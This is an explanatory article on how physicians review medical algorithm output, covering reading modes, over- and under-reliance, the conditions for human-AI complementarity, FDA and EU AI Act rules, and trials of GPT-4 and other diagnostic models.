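# Physicians Reviewing Algorithm Output: How the Design of the Interaction Affects Medical Decisions

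## What does it mean for a physician to review an algorithm's output?

Medical algorithms are programs that return information about a patient, such as a finding, a probability, a ranking, a set of similar past cases or a piece of text. They range from simple risk formulas to machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past examples, and large language models, which learn from text. Large language models can answer questions, discuss possible diagnoses or draft a report. All of these algorithms make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is review, in which a physician looks at the output and accepts, changes or rejects it. An override is a final decision that differs from the output.

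AHRQ, the US federal agency for research into the quality of healthcare, describes a change in the clinician's job from making decisions to reviewing an algorithm's output. The agency warns that review protects patients only if people review effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

How well physicians review an algorithm's output may depend on seemingly minor details, such as whether they see it before or after forming an opinion, and whether the screen shows a verdict, a probability or only some comparable cases. In a fixed mode, someone sets in advance how the physician and algorithm work together, and the arrangement is the same for every case or follows a stated rule. Fixed modes differ from systems in which a model learns from data which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a human.

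### One chest X-ray in seven fixed modes

Suppose a 62-year-old man has been coughing for two months. His chest X-ray shows a faint shadow near the top of the right lung, partly behind the collarbone. It could be a tumour, an old scar, or a rib crossing a blood vessel. The radiologist has to decide whether to send him for a CT scan, which is far more detailed than an X-ray. Her hospital has an algorithm that marks suspicious areas on X-rays and assigns a probability to each.

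In second reading, the radiologist studies the image alone and records her opinion before she sees the algorithm's output. If she called the image clear and the algorithm has marked the shadow at 70%, she looks again and keeps or revises her opinion. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that radiologists who use detection software this way to look for lung nodules (small round spots that may be early cancers) do significantly better than radiologists working alone. It also reports that many dislike second reading because an experienced radiologist already finds most nodules and spends much of the extra step dismissing false alarms.

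Concurrent reading removes the extra step. The algorithm's mark is on the image, or one click away, from the moment the physician opens it. She forms her opinion with the output in view and never records what she would have thought without it. According to Gleeson and colleagues, manufacturers had validated most commercial algorithms in radiology for one of these two uses.

The algorithm can also go first, with the physician only checking its output. The result "suspicious area, right upper lung" then stands unless the radiologist objects, and she examines that result instead of reading the whole image herself. In February 2023 Gleeson and colleagues wrote that no such system yet had a licence for clinical work, but they worried that junior radiologists on call would use products meant for second reading in this way and base their reports on the output.

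Sorting by risk, or triage, changes the queue. Suppose the man's X-ray is fortieth in line. The algorithm scores every waiting image and gives his a high score, so it moves to the top. In the mild version, the radiologist still reads every image but in a different order, so a wrong score makes a patient wait longer. In a stronger version, images with low scores go to fewer readers or to none, so a wrong score can lead to a missed diagnosis.

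Some algorithms retrieve similar past cases instead of giving a verdict. For the man with the cough, the algorithm might retrieve six earlier X-rays that resemble his, each with the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed, four of them scars and two tumours. The radiologist decides what these cases imply for him, and may well decide that two of the six do not look much like his X-ray.

In some systems, the algorithm drafts the report and the radiologist corrects and signs it. The draft may be a form with the fields already filled in, or a few sentences of free text from a large language model. Gleeson and colleagues expected such hybrid reports to become the norm, and held that for legal reasons every contribution from software must remain identifiable. Reviewing a draft differs from reviewing a finding alone because the radiologist must also check the prose. A shadow omitted from the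 draft is harder to catch than a wrong sentence, because there is no text about it to correct.

A fixed combination rule removes review altogether, because the radiologist only supplies an opinion and a formula determines the decision. The radiologist, who has not seen the algorithm's output, puts the chance of a tumour at 20%, and the algorithm returns 70%. Averaging the two gives 45%, so if the hospital scans everyone above 30%, the man gets his CT. Other rules combine yes-or-no answers. "Scan if either one flags the image" will find at least as many tumours as the radiologist or the algorithm alone, but more healthy people will be scanned. "Scan only if both flag it" will find no more tumours than either alone, but fewer healthy people will be scanned.

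Hospitals can combine these modes. The same algorithm might move the man's X-ray up the queue, show the mark while the radiologist reads the image, and then fill in the first lines of her report.

### How researchers count right and wrong

To score a physician or an algorithm, researchers compare their answers with a reference standard, the best available determination of the truth, such as a biopsy, a CT scan, a year of follow-up or the agreed opinion of several experts. This standard is sometimes not very good. Gleeson and colleagues point out that when developers take their labels from radiologists' readings, the labels reproduce the radiologists' mistakes and missed findings. For this reason, some authors accept only diagnoses from several radiologists or an expert panel.

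Now take 100 patients with chest X-rays, and let CT be the reference standard. It shows a nodule in 20 of them and none in the other 80. The algorithm's results might look like this:

| | Nodule on CT (20) | No nodule on CT (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flags the X-ray | 18 | 12 |
| Algorithm clears the X-ray | 2 | 68 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the algorithm correctly flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears, here 68 of 80, or 85%. Even at these rates, 12 of the 30 flags are false alarms, and a radiologist has to deal with each of them. An algorithm of this kind produces a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. With a lower threshold, the algorithm catches more nodules but also raises more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

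The same two measures apply to physicians. In a reader study, physicians judge a prepared set of cases like these hundred, usually with and without the algorithm, and researchers compare both sets of answers with the reference standard. If physicians do better with the algorithm than without it, the result is called augmentation. This is less demanding than complementarity, which requires physician and algorithm together to do better than either does alone. A mediocre reader can improve a good deal with help from a strong algorithm and still do worse than the algorithm alone.

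Reader studies are artificial, since no patient's treatment depends on the answers, and Gleeson and colleagues caution that performance in research may differ from performance in routine care. But these studies at least test the physician, while much of the published evidence concerns the algorithm alone. The guide cites an analysis of 100 radiology algorithms with the CE mark, which manufacturers need to sell a medical device in Europe. The analysts found no scientific proof of efficacy for 64 of them.

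### Over-reliance and under-reliance

In the table above, the algorithm's output is right for 86 patients (18 + 68) and wrong for 14 (2 + 12). A reviewing physician can therefore make two kinds of error, rejecting a right output or accepting a wrong one. The rate of the first is calculated out of 86 patients and the rate of the second out of 14.

Over-reliance is following output that is wrong. Its rate is the share of the 14 wrong outputs that the physician accepts. Automation bias is the tendency that produces it. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. An error of commission is acting on incorrect advice, as when the radiologist orders a CT because of one of the 12 false alarms. An error of omission is failing to act because the algorithm gave no prompt, as when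 she overlooks one of the 2 nodules that it missed.

Under-reliance, which some authors call automation neglect, means rejecting or discounting correct output. Its rate is the share of the 86 correct outputs that the physician overrides.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss both over-reliance and under-reliance. For example, if an algorithm is right about 86 of 100 patients, a radiologist who accepts every output also gets 86 right, with an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of zero. Her colleague catches 7 of the 14 wrong outputs but overrides 7 of the right ones. He also gets 79 + 7 = 86 patients right, but his over-reliance rate is 50% and his under-reliance rate is about 8%. Advice to be more sceptical of the software might help her, but would quite possibly make his decisions worse.

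These rates are hard to measure for two reasons. A good algorithm produces few wrong outputs, so a study with a hundred ordinary cases will estimate over-reliance from only a dozen or so, unless the experimenters deliberately plant errors. It is also hard to tell whether a wrong output caused the radiologist's mistake, since she might have missed that nodule anyway. With second reading, researchers can check whether she switched from right to wrong, because her first opinion is on record. Concurrent reading produces no first opinion, so they need a comparison with unaided readings of the same images.

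### Why review is the default

Part of the answer is legal. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's device rules, if it meets four criteria. The last is that the developer must intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

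The current FDA guidance, dated 29 January 2026, recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it uses, how they built and validated it, and on what data. It also recommends that the output alert the professional to relevant problems in the patient's data, such as missing or unexpected values. Under the guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the statute's criterion on review, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute by other means.

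The exemption would not cover the chest X-ray algorithm, because software that analyses a medical image remains a regulated device under another of the four criteria, however easily a radiologist can check its reasoning. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary with a recommended diagnosis for her to revise and finalise, provided the program meets the remaining criteria. It does intend to enforce them if the program also extracts the findings from the image.

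The test for exempt software is whether a professional could review the recommendation, not how often professionals actually catch errors. The FDA addresses the second question only by suggesting that some developers may need to run usability tests.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market, to design those systems so that people can effectively oversee them. According to the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the legislators call automation bias in the law itself.

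This duty does not yet bind makers of medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, sets 2 August 2028 as the starting date for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), a commentary for life sciences companies, confirms that this date applies to medical devices. Algorithms already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit how Article 14 applies to devices where the existing device rules protect patients equally well. More changes may follow. Calea Europeană, a Romanian news outlet, reported that the European Parliament's public health committee has backed removing duplicate requirements in the AI Act and the device rules,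 while asking for rules on how hospitals document and oversee high-risk devices.

Lawyers have questioned whether the Act should require awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias: the design of the system and the context in which people use it. For example, a radiologist who knows about automation bias may still have to read forty images in a morning, each already marked by the algorithm.

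## When can a physician and an imperfect algorithm together beat the better of the two?

Complementarity is harder to achieve than augmentation because the physician and algorithm together must beat whichever is better alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* that this had rarely been observed.

Whether it is possible depends on which cases each of them gets wrong, as well as on how many. Take an invented set of 100 chest X-rays:

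| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 70 | 10 |
| Physician wrong | 15 | 5 |

The physician alone scores 80 and the algorithm alone scores 85. They disagree on 25 X-rays, and one of them is right each time. If the physician could always tell which, the pair would score 95. If she tossed a coin at every disagreement, the pair would score about 82 or 83. This counts as augmentation because the pair beats the physician alone, even though she has no idea when to believe the algorithm.

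Suppose the physician chooses better than chance when she and the algorithm disagree. She keeps her own answer in 8 of the 10 cases where only she is right, and accepts the algorithm's in 12 of the 15 where only it is right. Adding the 70 cases where both are right, the pair scores 70 + 8 + 12 = 90. She has overruled the algorithm 11 times, 8 correctly and 3 wrongly, for a net gain of 5 over the algorithm's 85.

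Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this. They assume that when physician and algorithm agree on an answer, it becomes the final decision. Together they then beat the better of the two exactly when the physician is right more often than wrong when she overrules the algorithm, and the algorithm is right more often than wrong when she gives way to it. If the algorithm is the more accurate of the two, the first condition is enough.

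A physician who only chooses between the two existing answers can score at most 95. To score higher, she has to get some of the last 5 cases right, where both she and the algorithm were wrong. On a yes-or-no question, this means rejecting the answer that they both gave. It is easier when there are more possible answers, because the pair may settle on one that neither proposed, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. For example, the radiologist says scar and the algorithm says tumour. Because they disagree, she looks at the image again and recognises a rib crossing a blood vessel.

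### The break-even condition for review

A reviewing physician repairs some wrong outputs and spoils some right ones. Let a be the algorithm's accuracy, r the share of its wrong outputs that she repairs, and h the share of its right outputs that she spoils. After review, the share of correct decisions is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

which is greater than a only if

**(1 − a)r > ah**

Suppose the algorithm is right 90% of the time and the physician repairs 40% of its errors. Among 1,000 patients, the algorithm is wrong about 100, and she repairs 40 of these outputs. If she also spoils 40 of the 900 right outputs, the two together do no better than the algorithm alone, so h must stay below 40/900, or about 4.4%. If the algorithm is right only 70% of the time, she repairs 120 of 300 wrong outputs, and h must stay below about 17%. At 99% accuracy, she repairs only 4 outputs in 1,000, and h must stay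 below about 0.4%.

Better algorithms are therefore harder to improve by review even if the physician stays just as good at spotting errors, and she may get worse at it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models people who label data with an algorithm's help, and whose chance of catching an error depends on their effort. If they are paid only for accurate results, the cost of keeping them attentive rises without limit as the algorithm improves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a related result by Bastani and Cachon. Hospitals don't usually pay radiologists this way, but a radiologist who meets one wrong output in a hundred also has less reason to look for errors than one who meets ten. If r fell from 40% to 20% at 99% accuracy, the tolerable h would halve to 0.2%.

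The break-even condition counts every error equally, but a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary CT scan. A radiologist who catches 4 tumours the algorithm missed but sends 5 healthy people for a scan lowers accuracy, yet may do more good than harm. Review also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, includes both considerations in a rule that would work equally well for X-rays. If c is the burden of a review, L is the harm from an error, measured in the same units, and e is the share of decisions still wrong after review, then review is worthwhile only when the output's chance of being right is below 1 − e − c/L.

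Suppose e is 3%. If an error costs 100 times as much as a review, the radiologist should review any output with less than a 96% chance of being right. If it costs 20 times as much, the threshold falls to 92%. An output with a 95% chance of being right would therefore warrant review only in the first case. When review costs nothing, the rule reduces to the break-even condition above.

### Repairs and spoiled outputs in seven clinical studies

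Campagner and colleagues collected counts from seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an algorithm's output and made a final decision. The counts show whether the clinician's first answer, the algorithm and the final answer were right for each decision, which is enough to calculate r and h. The last column gives the break-even value, the share of the algorithm's right outputs that clinicians could have replaced with wrong answers before losing their advantage over the algorithm.

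| Study | Clinician alone | Algorithm alone | Final decision | r | h | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding potential | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
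| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11.2% | 24.6% |

All seven studies found augmentation, but only the last three found complementarity. In those three, the clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the algorithm. In the other four, the algorithm was more accurate, and the clinicians overrode too many of its correct outputs to match its accuracy.

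Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest instead that clinicians followed the algorithm too little. In the four studies without complementarity, clinicians abandoned a right answer for the algorithm's wrong one 169 times. They kept a wrong answer when the algorithm had the right one 1,339 times, nearly eight times as often. The knee MRI readers kept their own answer in 202 of the 223 cases where only they had been right, so they were willing to overrule the algorithm. They fell short because they also kept their own answer in 238 of the 284 cases where only the algorithm was right.

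Clinicians also sometimes reach a correct answer that neither they nor the algorithm gave at first. In the colorectal study, the clinician and the algorithm were both wrong in 1,371 cases, and the final decision was right in 245 of them. In the knee study, this happened in 1 of 83 such cases.

Seven studies are too few to show what produces complementarity. Five of them used simulated algorithms, and only the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used real ones. The largest gain, about 9 percentage points in the spinal X-ray study, comes from only 288 decisions.

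### Why confidence is a poor guide to disagreements

To win more disagreements than she loses, the physician needs some way to recognise the cases in which she is the better judge. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, analyse a model in which the pair's error rate on each type of case lies between the physician's and the algorithm's. In this model, the pair cannot beat the better of the two if one of them is better on every type of case, or if the physician always gives the algorithm the same weight. She must be better on some type of case, perhaps shadows behind the collarbone, and rely more on her own judgment there.

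Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following the more confident of the physician and the algorithm can fail even if both give calibrated probabilities. Calibrated means that, of all the patients to whom a radiologist gives a 90% chance of a tumour, 90% have one.

Suppose a physician gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of having a tumour, and 90 of them have one. The algorithm disagrees about 10 of the patients, giving each a 20% chance. If those 10 are exactly the patients without tumours, her 90% is correct over the whole group but wrong in every case where she and the algorithm disagree, even though she is the more confident of the two. If all 10 have tumours, she should ignore the algorithm. Her calibration is the same in both cases, so she can't use it to tell which one she is in.

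Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities from the physician and the algorithm into yes-or-no decisions will in some settings do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This is a worst-case result, so a rule that fails in some hypothetical hospital may work well in most real ones. But knowing that it works requires either independent judgments or records that compare the physician's judgment, the algorithm's output and the correct answer for the same patients.

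The one safe exception is when the physician is certain, because she can then overrule the algorithm without knowing anything else about it. A radiologist who sees that the suspicious nodule is a coat button doesn't need statistics on the algorithm's performance. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main responsibility and letting the other override only obvious mistakes, but their guarantee doesn't cover overrides made with only 95% certainty.

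Many physicians also don't know how accurate an algorithm is for their own patients. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when such a physician can be sure that using its output will help. If she believes the output is at least somewhat informative and the algorithm's errors tend to be in the opposite direction from hers, a cautious rule guarantees an improvement. If their errors tend to be in the same direction, the algorithm must be better or the physician worse for the guarantee to hold, in proportion to how closely the errors match.

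Byun and Wilder found that people and large language models made errors in the same direction on forecasting and social science questions. Prompting the models to concentrate on what others may have missed reduced these shared errors but didn't consistently remove them. The study didn't test medical judgments, but the same pattern is easy to imagine in radiology, where a shadow half hidden by a bone is hard for physicians and algorithms alike.

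### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared evidence causes problems even when the physician and the algorithm agree, because people may treat the two judgments as independent when both rest partly on the same facts. This error is called correlation neglect.

In an invented example, a patient has a 10% chance of a tumour, or odds of 1 to 9, before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in people with a tumour as in people without one, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The algorithm flags the image, and its flag has a likelihood ratio of 6.

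If the algorithm's evidence is independent of hers, she should multiply by both ratios:

1/9 × 3 × 6 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

Now suppose that the algorithm's evidence already contains hers. It detected the same shadow and added something about the texture that she couldn't see. The ratio of 6 then covers everything that either of them knows, and she should use it alone:

1/9 × 6 = 6/9, or odds of 2 to 3, a probability of 40%.

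A radiologist who multiplies by both ratios anyway counts the shadow twice and arrives at 67% when the right answer is 40%. If her hospital does biopsies above 50%, the patient gets a lung biopsy that the evidence doesn't justify. The algorithm's output was sound and would have been useful if she had known what it was based on.

### When information helps and its use does harm

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, a theoretical paper from February 2026, build correlation neglect into a general model. They measure performance by expected loss, the average cost of a decision's distance from the truth. Their central equation is

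**benefit of assistance = marginal value of the algorithm's information − behavioural penalty**

The marginal value is how much an ideal reasoner could reduce the loss by adding the algorithm's output to what the physician already knows. The behavioural penalty is the extra loss from the real physician's less than ideal use of the output. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, she would have done better without the algorithm. The equation holds for measures such as squared error.

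An algorithm's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it adds to a physician's judgment. A very accurate algorithm may add almost nothing if it re-reads an X-ray that an expert has already read well. It can add much more when it and the physician use independent evidence, as in an example from Amin and colleagues. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the physician and algorithm each detect 70% of cases and falsely flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, probably too low to justify treatment, but two flags raise it to 83%.

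In the model, evidence is a pool of small cues, some available only to the physician, some only to the algorithm and some to both. The overlap is the share of the algorithm's cues that the physician already has. If she has 6 of its 10 cues, the overlap is 0.6. Amin and colleagues ask who decides best as the algorithm improves. Besides augmentation and complementarity, they distinguish impairment, in which the assisted physician does worse than the unaided physician, and automation, in which the algorithm alone does best.

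For a physician who fully neglects the overlap, there are three patterns. The strength of a judgment is its precision, the inverse of its variance. Let P be the precision of what is known before anyone examines the patient, H the physician's and A the algorithm's, and let λ be the overlap. The unaided physician's loss is 1/(P + H) and the algorithm's is 1/(P + A). With T = P + H + A, the assisted physician's loss is

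1/T + 2λA/T²

The second term is the price of overlap. Setting P and H to 1, as Amin and colleagues do in their charts, their formulas give these results:

| Overlap | Physician alone is best | Assisted physician is best | Algorithm alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | never | A below 1.55 | A above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (0.67) | A below 0.68 | A from 0.68 to 1.10 | A above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | A below 1 | never | A above 1 |

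When overlap is low (below ½), even a weak algorithm helps, because most of what it adds is new. When overlap is intermediate, a weak algorithm does harm, a stronger one produces complementarity, and a still stronger one does best alone. When overlap is high, the physician and algorithm together never beat the better of the two. The boundary between intermediate and high overlap is ½ + H/(2(P + H)), which is 0.75 here.

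In the model, a weak, redundant algorithm can make a physician's decisions worse, but the harm can be small. In this example, with an overlap of 0.67, the assisted physician's loss is never more than about 2% above her unaided loss.

### Does automation eventually win?

In all three patterns, the algorithm alone does best once it is good enough, and Amin and colleagues call automation "inevitable". This conclusion assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, that loss is squared error, and that the overlap stays the same as the algorithm improves. The last of these is roughly true if the algorithm draws more cues at random from the same pool, but not if it gains access to a new kind of scan. The most important assumption is that the physician never learns to allow for the overlap. If she used the output ideally, she would never do worse than the algorithm, and automation would have no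 advantage in accuracy.

The pool of cues is also limited, so automation is inevitable in the model only if the algorithm has access to enough of them. Suppose the overlap is 0.45 and half of the physician's cues, such as how the patient looks and what he says about his cough, are unavailable to the algorithm. By the paper's formulas, the algorithm's precision then can't exceed about 1.11 times hers, well below the 1.55 times at which it would do better alone.

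In a later paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the same team (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version for yes-or-no decisions that adds the physician's trust in the algorithm. They show that distrust can protect a physician who neglects overlap, because she gives less weight to the evidence she counts twice. If she gives the output half its proper weight, impairment is possible only when the overlap exceeds 0.75, compared with 0.5 at full weight. But she also wastes more of a good algorithm's information, so automation becomes preferable sooner.

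The data come from 315 online workers who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing a large language model's answer. Assistance raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%. The workers gave the model's information only about a quarter of its ideal weight, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. Those paired with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reached 85%, while the model alone scored 88%. Those paired with Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model from Meta, scored about the same as the model alone, at 80% and 79% respectively.

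Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using only the worker's confidence and the model's usual accuracy on that question. The rule did 2.6 points better than the workers with GPT-4o, mostly by choosing the model's answer more often, but 1.4 points worse with Llama. They attribute the workers' advantage with Llama to their ability to read the weaker model's answer and judge its reasoning.

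They caution that estimates from online workers may not apply to medicine, but there is some evidence from radiologists. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics paper on how people use algorithmic advice, reports that radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues showed both faults, giving the algorithm's predictions too little weight and overlooking how much those predictions depended on information the radiologists already had.

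## Do physicians who see the output outperform the algorithm alone?

Physicians who see the output probably don't outperform the algorithm alone, on average. The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the algorithm did alone, and how well people did with the algorithm's help. The participants were doctors, students and online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the output, as physicians do when they review it.

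The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues expressed every difference in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g. If radiologists' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes large language models. For Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched the literature, selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, but the results are similar:

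| | 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Assisted people compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Assisted people compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Both analyses showed augmentation on average but no complementarity. The 2026 figure of −0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, which they call a "sanity check", so some of the numbers may be wrong.

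These averages combine experiments with very different results. In the 2024 analysis, when people alone were better than the algorithm, assisted people outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the algorithm was better, assisted people fell short of it by 0.54. The seven clinical studies in the previous section split the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the algorithm. One experiment they describe tested three tasks with the same interface and an algorithm that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and assisted people 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and assisted people 69%, which was lower than the algorithm's score.

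Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, because people who are better than the algorithm only have to beat their own unaided performance.

In the 2024 analysis, results also depended on the type of task. When choosing between fixed options, as in most diagnostic experiments, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). They did slightly better at creating open-ended content (+0.19), but that gain could be due to chance. Showing the algorithm's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task had better results compared with both people alone and the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses because experiments that differ in one respect usually differ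 in others too.

Neither meta-analysis is specifically medical, but *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, an article on language models in medicine, describes a medical one covering 83 studies. Generative models were right 52.1% of the time, about the same as non-expert physicians, while experts did 15.8% better. The analysis compared models alone with physicians alone, so it can't show how physicians perform when they see the output.

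### GPT-4 on written cases

Randomised trials can show whether physicians who see an algorithm's output outperform the algorithm alone. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them medical. Among the trials of large language models, later researchers keep returning to one from late 2023.

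For that trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use only their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. The graders didn't know which group an answer came from.

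Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone three times on the same six cases, and its median score was 92%. They estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without GPT-4, but the confidence interval is wide (2 to 30) because the model gave only 18 answers.

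*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 critical review, points out that this trial's interval rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. So the trial doesn't prove that GPT-4 is no help to physicians, though people often cite it as proof.

The trial also doesn't explain why physicians with access to GPT-4 scored so far below GPT-4 alone. They may have written poor prompts, held on to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the researchers tested none of these explanations. Inexperience may also have contributed, since 9 of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had used a large language model at most once. For a later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, researchers built a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions for working through a diagnosis with a physician.

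A second trial by Goh's group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, had a more favourable result. It tested decisions about patient care, which often have no single right answer. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about five written cases, and the researchers scored the answers against criteria that experts had agreed on over several rounds. Physicians with GPT-4 scored roughly 6 points higher than those with only the usual resources.

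GPT-4 may be more useful for planning care than for diagnosis. But the first trial was small, and its confidence interval includes a gain of 6 points, so the two results may not conflict.

### Certified software and the need for a control group

Neither trial used a product made for diagnosis. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (September 2026) reported on a trial of one, Prof. Valmed, which is based on a large language model and can be sold for medical use under European rules. Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and his colleagues randomised 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with either the software or their usual resources. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The researchers have published the trial as a preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed.

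The physicians' first choice was right in 33.3% of cases with the software and 35.0% without it. The software alone also scored 33.3%. When any of three suggested diagnoses could be the correct one, physicians with the software scored 49.2%, the software alone 47.6% and physicians without it 39.2%, but the difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be due to chance. Physicians with the software therefore did about as well as the software alone, and not clearly better than physicians without it.

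They were faster, at 94 seconds per case compared with 206. They were also overconfident, with an average confidence of 57% in diagnoses that were right a third of the time. Knitza and colleagues found signs of substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance, though these analyses were exploratory. The study also used only three cases, so an algorithm that always solved one of them and never the other two would score 33.3%.

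Physicians in the trial gave a diagnosis before using any help and another afterwards. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% in the control group, which used the usual resources. Without the control group, the software would have appeared to cause an 11-point gain that physicians could also achieve by looking things up.

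*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* had 42 orthopaedic physicians judge the same 40 cases twice, the second time after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Gains of about 25 points are probably too large to come only from judging the cases a second time, but a before-and-after comparison like this one can't separate that effect from the model's.

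In at least one randomised trial, people assisted by an algorithm outperformed it, though they were medical students. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were more accurate than both a control group and the model alone. The assisted students also spent an average of 505 seconds on each case, compared with 287 in the control group. The physicians with Prof. Valmed saved time but did not outperform the algorithm. The students may have used the extra time to check the model's suggestions, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the different results.

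### Is the comparison with the algorithm alone fair?

GPT-4's score of 92% is the most striking number in these trials, and there are several reasons to be careful with it.

Goh and colleagues refined the prompt over several attempts before running the model alone, while the physicians wrote their own prompts. The answers the physicians saw may have been much worse than those that scored 92%. The gap between assisted physicians and GPT-4 alone therefore reflects both right answers that physicians rejected and right answers that they never received, so the trial can't provide the rates needed for the break-even condition.

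The objection affects the explanation more than the practical conclusion. A hospital could build a well-tested prompt into its software, as Goh and colleagues suggest. Every physician would then see the better answers, but it is unclear whether they would accept them.

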